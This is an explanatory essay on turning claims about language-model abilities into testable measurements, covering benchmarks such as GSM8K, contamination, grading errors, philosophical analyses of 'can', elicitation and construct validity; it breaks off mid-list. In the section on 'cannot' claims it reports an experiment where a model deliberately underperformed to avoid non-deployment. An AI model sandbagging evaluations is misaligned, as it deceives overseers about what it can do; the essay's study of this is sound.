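# Turning claims about what language models can do into measurable tests

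## Why a test score does not by itself show an ability

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do tools that write software or summarise legal documents. The people who build, buy and regulate these systems often say that a particular model can do a particular thing, such as reason, plan or work out what somebody else believes. Such a statement is called a capability claim, and the usual evidence for one is a test score.

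A score records how many answers met some rule for correctness. Nobody can observe the ability itself, so anyone who says a model has it is making an inference. Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as intelligence, which they call constructs. The inference is harder in one respect for language models, because their training gives them ways to reach a right answer that few human test-takers have.

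### How a model comes to answer a question

Language models work in tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the words "The capital of France is", a model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay. The choice of token is often partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

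The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that are set during training. Most companies keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The long first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. Throughout this stage, the task was next-token prediction: the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real document, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. The team then trained the models on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents.

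A model at this point is good at continuing text but less good at doing what a user wants, so it goes through post-training. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, the team first trained on examples of good responses, then on pairs of a better and a worse response, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good attempts, such as a correct answer that a program can check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo model was trained on about 2.3 million worked examples, written by two other language models, and about 200,000 pairs. Practice at answering questions began before post-training, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the 100-billion-token stage too.

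After training, the main thing a tester controls is the prompt, the text that the model receives. A prompt can hold just the question, or it can start with a few solved examples for the model to imitate. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the form of those examples can greatly change a model's score. In one example, a man with 5 tennis balls buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only "The answer is 11," while the other version first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The paper calls these intermediate steps a chain of thought. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% on a set of school mathematics problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with eight chain-of-thought examples, with no change to its parameters.

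Two control experiments help to explain the jump in scores. Scores stayed about the same as with ordinary prompts when the examples led the models to write a row of dots instead of the steps, and also when the reasoning came after the answer. So the benefit seems to come from writing the steps before the answer, where every later token can depend on them. The benefit also depended on model size, and the technique lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

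Developers have since trained some models to think step by step without being told to. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) therefore left out the instruction to think step by step when testing "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1.

### From phenomenon to claim

PaLM's school problems came from GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. GSM8K is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions (items) and a scoring rule. It has about 8,500 items, 1,000 for testing and the rest for training. Each takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver must work out how many each person gets (six).

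*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides any test of a model's ability into four linked parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. "Phenomenon" here means what psychologists call a "construct".

For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems, which also require reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic, so a model could fail because it lacks either skill. (Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator to help with the arithmetic.) The metric is exact match, which scores only the final number and ignores the working. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct number by flawed reasoning. How often that happens depends on the model and the questions. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from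 LaMDA, a Google model, and found two where the reasoning was wrong and the number was right by coincidence. Such coincidences would be much more common with yes-or-no questions.

When OpenAI announced GSM8K, it reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60% on problems from the set and its own system 55%, and concluded that the system solved about 90% as many problems as real children. That figure follows from the two scores, but a claim about reasoning would need much more support, especially because the system wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem and a second model chose which one to submit, while the children presumably had one attempt. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they have doubts about extending the result to logical reasoning in general.

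### How strong the links usually are

GSM8K is one of the better cases. To find out what is typical, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model then screened titles and abstracts, which left 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially modified benchmark. The automatic screening looks tolerable, since it dropped one of the nine relevant papers in a sample of 50 that the team also sorted by hand.

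| Link | What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| Phenomenon | The definition is contested | 47.8% of the definitions given |
| Metric | The paper uses statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% of benchmarks |
| Claim | The paper offers evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% of benchmarks |

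The 16.0% figure is probably the most damaging, because without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader cannot tell whether a model that leads by two points is better or scored higher by chance. The 53.4% figure concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. It makes the field look somewhat better than it is, since the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better captured what users want. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

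The 47.8% refers to phenomena with many competing definitions or no clear one, probably including "reasoning", the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Although 47.8% is just under half, the paper's own codebook has more entries marked contested (225) than widely agreed (203), so the figure is best read as "about half".

The reviewers also often disagreed. Two people independently coded 46 of the papers, and the team measured their agreement with a kappa statistic, on which 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. The mean over 30 questions was .524, which is moderate, but kappa varied widely between questions. It was .902 for whether a metric needs access to the model itself or only to its outputs. The two reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether the paper defined its phenomenon at all. Kappa for a yes-or-no question is twice the agreement rate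 minus one, so it was .073 here, close to chance.

The 78.2% figure is therefore uncertain. Either the question put to the reviewers was vague, or many papers are so unclear that two experts cannot agree on whether they contain a definition. The second possibility would support the review's main complaint. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse.

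### Other explanations of a high score

Scores on GSM8K have risen sharply. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, from what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model trained on their problems would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of them, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had. By January 2025 the leading models solved about 95%, according to Vendrow and colleagues, and in November 2026 LLM Reference, a website that collects scores, listed 96.06% for a model with 27 billion parameters. Better reasoning very likely explains much of the rise for today's models, but a tester has to rule out three other explanations before treating a high score as strong evidence of ability.

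A model may score well on a test because it has memorised the answers. Developers gather training text from the internet, where popular benchmarks are posted and discussed. The presence of test items or close copies in the training data is called contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues checked for it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K with new problems that no model could have been trained on. Contamination can also distort research on training methods. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if a model has already been trained on the test items, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its score as much as rewards for correct answers.

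A model may also be following a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test without the ability in question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "yes" to nearly everything. It scored 99.7% and 87.8% on the two groups of questions where "yes" was correct, but 16.0% and 3.0% on the two where "no" was correct. Only this breakdown shows that the model had close to no grasp of the logic, because its overall accuracy of 54.8% could be mistaken for a weak grasp.

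A model may also score well because the task is common in its training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a list of post-training data for Olmo 3 that includes about 50,000 examples from a set named "Persona GSM" and about 150,000 from one named "Persona MATH", in the style of two well-known mathematics benchmarks. That much practice on similar questions can raise a model's score even if it has never seen any of the test items. Practice does not show that the ability is missing, but a model might do very well on familiar kinds of word problem and poorly on a rarer kind that is no harder. Part of its success would then be an artefact of training, meaning that it comes from what the data happened to contain, and a claim about reasoning in general would overstate what the model can do.

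### Low scores mislead too

A test score can also understate a model's ability. PaLM solved fewer than a fifth of the GSM8K problems with ordinary prompts, but more than half with a different kind of prompt.

A model can fail a test because the questions are flawed. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues later put the share of flawed items at about 5%. In one, a farm has ten stalls at the start of the problem and twenty by the end. A wrong answer to such an item is not evidence about a model's arithmetic. In most of the fifteen older benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up, bad items and wrong answer keys accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model still made some real errors, which people had missed because they usually dismissed the last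 5% as noise.

The grading can also be at fault. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks on which leading models appeared to struggle. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), even though this equals the answer key's √6P/18. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. Those two scores are not directly comparable, because the corrected set keeps only 116 of 202 questions. The comparison is cleaner for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. There, 49 of 50 questions were kept (29 of them after repairs), and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

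For four of the six benchmarks in the audit, including the Humanity's Last Exam questions, the physicists checked only items where all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong. This works well for finding undeserved failures, but it cannot find undeserved successes, such as a wrong answer that matches a wrong key. The corrected scores on those four benchmarks could therefore be somewhat too high.

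## Stating exactly what the model is said to be able to do

Even with sound questions and a correct answer key, a tester has to decide what claim a score is evidence for. It is hard to see what would make "the model can reason" false, since supporters can cite any puzzle the model solves and critics any puzzle it fails. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes research that rated test items by how much they demand of different abilities. The research team concluded that the conflicting studies on whether AI models can reason are each partly right. Two such studies could both be correct if, for instance, one used easier problems than the other.

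To be testable, a claim must specify a system, an act and a range of items. It must also specify the background conditions (everything around the model that a tester sets, such as the prompt and the time limit), the success condition (the rule for what counts as doing the thing), and how reliably the model has to meet that rule.

### The parts of the claim

The name "Claude" might refer to a trained network, or to a chatbot that combines that network with hidden instructions, a search tool and filters. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) choose the narrower meaning and define a language model as just the function from tokens to next-token scores that its parameters and architecture compute. They count everything else as background conditions, including the rule for picking a token. They call this choice largely conventional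 and suggest, as a rule of thumb, that testers can treat a feature as part of the model if every evaluation holds it fixed. On their view, further training produces a different model because it changes the parameters.

Regulation also distinguishes models from AI systems. The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) covers providers of models with "systemic risk", not AI systems, so it matters whether a test result describes a model or a system. A claim can also be about the people using a model. "Inexperienced programmers can write malware with this model" might be true even if the model cannot write malware alone, and testing it would require inexperienced programmers as participants.

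Adding two positive two-digit integers is a simple example of an act. An item is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is that the output equals their sum. The same item can be worded in different ways, such as "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The wording belongs to the background conditions, so a tester can vary it without changing the claim. The items have to match the act, which Harding and Sharadin illustrate with Kevin, an imaginary expert who is supposed to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If testers show Kevin only Yuan dynasty vases, the results are evidence of his ability to judge Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike.

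*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports the background conditions of its main runs in detail. It lists the model, the software that called it, the times of the first and last calls, a limit of 2,700 seconds, and the absence of tools. It gives the output cap as 64,000 for Haiku 5.5 and 128,000 for Opus 5, presumably in tokens. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it gives the cap only as the command-line program's default, so anyone repeating the test would have to find out what that default was in October 2026.

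Researchers disagree most about how reliably a model must succeed. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measures capability as the chance of at least one success in k independent tries. If the chance of success on one try is p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead requires the chance of success to exceed zero by a sufficient margin, to exclude lucky guesses. The right standard depends on the use. One success in 100 may be enough if a program can check every answer, but not if a user acts on a single answer.

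An average pass rate also does not show how many tasks a model can do reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a made-up model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. In one case, it solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts, but no task on all four attempts. Both patterns can produce a pass rate of 60%, yet a user could depend on the model for six tasks in the first case and none in the second.

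### From a naive test to a definition

Harding and Sharadin build their account by repairing a deliberately crude protocol. The tester picks one item, fixes one set of background conditions and runs the model once. Under this protocol, the model has the ability if and only if that run succeeds.

One obvious problem is luck, since Kevin might look at a single forgery and guess correctly. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer that a real model produces, so the naive protocol would occasionally credit it with almost any ability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one of which is "57", it would answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly once in 100,000 tries, on average. It would almost never answer two such questions correctly in a row. This is why reliability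 is required. The more reliably a model succeeds across a range of suitable items, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. How much reliability is enough depends on the ability. For a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

The naive protocol also treats every failure as proof of inability. Kevin may fail to spot a forgery because the room is dark, but he still has his expertise. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and what a person or system does on a given occasion performance, a distinction they trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky. The usual definition of competence refers to a person's knowledge, which may seem out of place for a computer program. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, therefore define it as a system's computational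 capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

They describe several ways in which a model's performance can fall short of its competence:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill. Asking a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences.
- The model may have too little room to compute. Some models fail a problem with a short written chain of thought and solve it with a longer one.
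- Another process inside the network may interfere. Small networks trained on a type of addition sometimes contained a general method while memorised answers still disrupted their output.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that the probabilities a model assigns to text reflect its competence, while its answers to prompts reflect its performance. This distinction works well for grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from tests of whether a model tracks somebody's false belief, which a model may fail only because it cannot answer in the required format. The distinction works less well for long calculations, because a model may assign the right answer a low probability until it has written out the steps.

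Harding and Sharadin require that an ability can stay the same while performance changes with the prompt. Combined with reliability, this suggests a definition they call the orthodox analysis, which they think most practitioners assume. It holds that a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions.

The orthodox analysis still allows success by coincidence. Kevin may have seen all the test vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most worn. The analysis has an equally awkward result for models. A prompting method is any procedure that turns an item into an input. A tester could therefore write a program that works out each sum and puts the answer in the prompt, with an instruction to repeat it. Any model that can copy a number would then be right every time,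 and so would be able to add according to the orthodox analysis.

Harding and Sharadin's third requirement, non-coincidence, is that an account should explain why coincidental successes are not evidence of the ability and give testers a way to identify them. To meet it, they borrow from a philosophical tradition that says a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across items when it "tries" to do X. "Tries" is shorthand for the model's output being best explained by its being directed at X. A tester can check whether a model is trying to add by changing the input, since its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" becomes "plus".

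The conditional analysis changes which outputs a tester counts. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 items, attempts the other 60 and gets 57 of those right. Its success rate is 57% overall but 95% on the items it attempts. The analysis uses the 95% figure, though this becomes weaker evidence as the tester discards more outputs. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with a general ability if it attempts only a narrow range of items.

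### Some hard cases

Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. The answer is correct, but the best explanation is that the model is repeating the number it was given. It would presumably output 57 for 24 + 34 too. Under the conditional analysis, the tester sets this output aside and doesn't count it as evidence for or against the model's ability to add.

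Harding and Sharadin conclude that if a content filter blocked every harmful output of a certain kind, the model would still have the general ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together would not. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which a person has the general ability to break but cannot break while it is wrapped.

The case is harder if training, rather than a filter, prevents the output. Suppose post-training worked so well that no prompt could lead a model to try to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem for their analysis. They point to a fix from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016), according to which John can swim across a river if some action is practically available to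 him that would get him across if he tried it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. In the imagined case that probability is close to zero, so on this account the model has lost the ability.

The repair matters less for the post-training methods they discuss. They argue that these methods mostly make a model attempt harmful tasks less often, without changing how often it succeeds when it does attempt them. That would explain why clever prompts or a little retraining can bring the behaviour back.

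Harding and Sharadin deny that a model has a general ability if it has memorised every item it will ever be given, but they allow that it has the ability in that setting. They compare it to Kevin, who identifies forged vases from memory. An auctioneer could safely employ him to check only vases he has seen before. They add that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase there is, it would seem fair to say that he could detect forgeries. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases.

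Stating the range of items removes most of the disagreement between these positions. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of positive two-digit integers, so a table could cover them all, leaving no new cases. A model with that table can add two-digit integers in Harding and Sharadin's sense, but it cannot add integers in general.

### Objections to "trying"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves abilities for agents. On this view, a glass is disposed to break when struck but has no abilities, and perhaps a language model has none either. Harding and Sharadin reply that people routinely talk about what non-agents can and cannot do, as when they say that an enzyme cannot digest certain proteins. Their analysis requires only that one explanation of a model's outputs predict them better than others, not that the model have a will or intentions, and they do not insist on calling this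 "trying". They therefore need not settle whether AI systems have stable internal states that work like beliefs, a dispute that *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats as largely empirical.

A tester could also define capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, as *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) does. The paper uses terms such as "shutdown avoidance" only as labels for kinds of output. This approach is simpler, but a model that refuses every item looks the same as one that gets every item wrong, unless the protocol scores refusals separately from wrong answers.

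A more serious difficulty is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. Harding and Sharadin concede that no behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that produce identical outputs in all conditions, and that testers may need to look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise finds no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

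Some philosophers doubt that "would succeed if it tried" explains ability even in humans. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that newer theories of this type share some of the problems of the old ones, and Kearl and Wallace suggest that probably no such theory will succeed. But one of their main complaints is that these theories take some basic abilities for granted. They consider this acceptable in a theory that only aims to sort true claims from false ones, which is mainly what a tester needs to do.

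Trying also comes in degrees, which the conditional analysis does not capture. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had some random error. In a separate task, the models only estimated the height of one block, and the team used their errors to simulate how tall a tower each model would build if it fully used its measuring ability. The team then divided each model's actual improvement over random choice by its simulated improvement, so a score of 1 meant full use and 0 meant no better than random.

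The team tested the models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. A poor tower is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at measuring, even if the model was clearly trying to build a tall one.

### "Can", "cannot", "finds harder" and "tends to"

To support a claim that a model can do something, a tester needs to find only one set of background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, provided that the successes are not coincidental. The tester can therefore use the most favourable prompt available, and a failure with a worse prompt does not refute the claim.

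"Cannot" is much harder to support, because it means that the model fails under every set of background conditions, and nobody can try them all. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) conclude that testers of such claims should use the strongest possible prompting. Testing PaLM with only ordinary prompts would have led to badly underestimating its arithmetic ability.

Models can also underperform strategically. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model did worse after reading that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. For such reasons, the European code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying to find conditions under which a model shows what it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation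 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tools, prompt engineering and further training among the code's examples. If a model still fails a task, the evidence better supports the claim that it did not do the task despite that much effort than the claim that it cannot.

Comparative claims are easier to test. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable English, and 13% when it was improbable. They used basic prompts, which was reasonable because they claimed only that improbable sentences are harder, and they tested both kinds the same way. A better prompt might have raised both scores, but it might also have closed the gap, so a comparative claim is safest when it holds under several sets of conditions. A gap remained in a later model trained to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*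 (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 47% on the least probable sentences and 92% on the most probable.

Harding and Sharadin argue that when two models are compared, each should be tested under the conditions that suit it best, because the same prompt may handicap one more than the other. Test conditions also affect comparisons between models and people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which humans beat language models on complicated sentences after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

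A claim that a model "tends to" do something is about its behaviour in the situations it ordinarily meets, so a tester should sample those situations rather than search for the most favourable prompt. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls such tendencies propensities. They need a different kind of scale from abilities, because more of an ability generally helps, while a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, an item in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model that took the first and a reckless one that took the third would both choose badly.

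The team therefore gives each item a lower limit b<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit b<sub>u</sub>. If θ is the strength of the tendency, the chance of success is proportional to σ(a(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)) × σ(a(b<sub>u</sub> − θ)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is. The chance is highest when θ is midway between the limits. Removing the upper limit leaves a standard formula for ability. The team made the items easy so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability.

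### One claim rewritten

Here is one way to turn "the model can reason" into a claim that a test could refute:

> The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model solves newly written English word problems that take two to eight steps of whole-number arithmetic. On at least 90% of such problems, its final number is correct in at least nine of ten attempts. The model is given only the text of the problem, has no tools, and uses the developer's recommended sampling settings with up to 16,000 tokens for its response.

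A tester with a different use in mind would choose different numbers. "Newly written" is meant to exclude memorised answers, and the word "reason" has been dropped because the sentence describes only what the model has to do. If the model met the standard on only 70% of a large sample of problems, the claim would be false. The model might still be able to solve such problems reliably with a better prompt, and a tester would have to look for such a prompt before denying that.

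## Defining the ability before testing it

The claim about Olmo 3 is easy to test because it doesn't use the word "reason", but this also makes it less useful. People ask whether a model can reason because they want to know how it will handle problems that nobody has tried it on, such as a contract dispute or a fault in an engine. A tester who keeps the word has to define it precisely first. Otherwise nobody can say whether a set of questions is a good test of reasoning.

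### From a word to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by a term. For "mathematical reasoning", that might include proving theorems, estimating quantities and finding the mistake in somebody else's working.
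- The systematised concept is the explicit definition that a tester adopts for a particular purpose. It states which observable signs of the ability (indicators) count and how they combine.
- The measuring instrument is what the tester actually uses, such as a set of items, a scoring rule and instructions for graders.
- The measurements are the scores that the instrument produces.

The right definition of an ability depends on the purpose of the test. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) give the example of a software engineer who wants to know how accurate a model's mathematics will be in an application, and a cognitive scientist who wants to compare the model's reasoning with human thinking. Existing benchmarks of mathematical reasoning also use different indicators, and may score the final answers, the correctness of the steps, or the number of redundant steps.

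The framework's main benefit is that it separates disagreements about the definition from disagreements about the instrument. Suppose a critic says that GSM8K does not measure mathematical reasoning because it contains no proofs. This is an objection to the definition, and collecting more word problems would not answer it. If the critic instead complains that the grader rejects correct answers written in an unusual form, the tester can fix the grader without changing the definition. Wallach and colleagues add that teachers or mathematicians can join an argument about a definition even if they could not follow the test's code.

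They find that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, the MATH paper describes its set of competition problems in terms of problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper is concerned with what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Both benchmarks are called tests of mathematical reasoning, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

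### Three accounts of validity

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for checking an instrument, from whether it looks reasonable to what happens when people act on its scores. Psychologists disagree about what such evidence should establish. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential answers.

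Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of expected relations to other constructs and to things that people can observe. Reasoning, for instance, should be observable in how well people solve syllogisms and continue number sequences. It should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, but have little to do with emotional intelligence. On this account, a tester has to write down the network before building the test, and then check whether the scores fit it. If scores on a "reasoning" test correlated with emotional intelligence but not with working memory, there would be reason to doubt that the test measured reasoning, however difficult its questions.

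Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane held that a tester validates an inference from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out this account in four steps: state the inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Suppose a company wants to infer from a GSM8K score that a model can check invoices. The conditions might be that the arithmetic in invoices is like the arithmetic in GSM8K, that the model had not seen the test answers, and that it can read an invoice. The last condition could easily be false, and the score would then still be good evidence about word problems but not about invoices.

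Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004 that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. For a test of a language model's reasoning, researchers would need evidence that something in the model is its reasoning ability and that a change in it would change the score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adopt this definition and use an example from psychology to show how long gathering such evidence can take. Psychologists began to propose in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to build the case that the two are connected but distinct.

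Supporters of all three accounts would reject a score that came from leaked answers, but for different reasons. Under one account, the score would probably not fit the network. Under another, it would break a condition of the inference. Under the third, the score would be caused by the leak rather than the ability.

### The case for networks and the replies to it

Freiesleben argues that the nomological account suits current research on language models best. The objection to the causal account is that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. The existence of such attributes is controversial even in people. The inferential account avoids this problem, but it does little to help testers work out what reasoning is, because it focuses on how they use the scores. A nomological network gives the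 construct a meaning without requiring anyone to show that it exists.

A defender of the causal account can point to interpretability research, the search for mechanisms inside a model that produce its outputs. If researchers found a component they could strengthen or weaken, and scores on many different reasoning tasks rose and fell with it, they would have the kind of evidence Borsboom asks for. Freiesleben replies that the mechanisms found so far mostly concern narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. That objection applies only to the present evidence, so it will weaken if the research succeeds. Sühr and colleagues also note that experimenters can alter a model's parameters, training data or prompt and then rerun the test from a fresh start, which they cannot do with a person. Borsboom's causal condition may therefore be easier to check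 for models than for humans, even if the existence condition is harder.

A stricter defender could say that if models do not reason, nobody can measure their reasoning and people should stop using the word for them. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because the word can be useful for describing and predicting what models do. But part of the dispute is whether it leads to good predictions.

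Borsboom also complains that correlations are never enough, which is a serious problem for language models in particular. Larger models trained on more text tend to do better at most things. Sühr and colleagues point out that a new "intelligence" benchmark may correlate with older ones only because they all track the amount of computation used in pretraining. A positive correlation between a reasoning test and a working-memory test is therefore weak evidence that either test measures the ability it is named for. A prediction that two scores will be unrelated is riskier and so more informative, though the general advantage of larger models could make it fail even when both tests are good.

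Another defence of the inferential account is that it can absorb the nomological one. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network behind them. The network then becomes one part of the argument from a score to a conclusion, and the tester still has to supply the rest. A network might establish what "reasoning" means, but a company would still not know whether to trust the model with its invoices. Regulators and buyers already care about the legal and ethical consequences of scores, and Freiesleben grants that the inferential tradition will matter more as attention moves to those consequences.

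This suggests that the choice depends on the claim. A claim about word problems of a stated kind needs a sound inference from a sample of those problems to the rest, and hardly needs a network. But a claim that a model can reason needs something like a network, because "reason" could otherwise mean almost anything.

### Reasoning as one of several human abilities

The network Freiesleben proposes as a starting point comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it as a three-layer hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed above them, and general intelligence at the top. Nearly all major IQ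 tests now follow the theory.

In this approach, the tester measures reasoning with several benchmarks, one for each narrow ability, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 (the answer is 21), solving syllogisms, or planning a series of steps. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the results. The tester then collects scores for many models and checks whether reasoning relates to the other broad abilities as the network predicts.

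If the results do not fit the network, either the benchmarks or the network could be wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark-making is still immature. That is sensible up to a point, but a tester who always blames the benchmarks will never learn that the human theory does not fit models. It would help to decide in advance which results would lead to a change in the network.

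*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the CHC list and give each a tenth of the total score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version of the list, including smell, touch and several kinds of bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave those out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs.

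One of the ten is "on-the-spot reasoning", meaning the deliberate but flexible control of attention to solve new problems that learned habits and scripts alone cannot solve. It has five parts:

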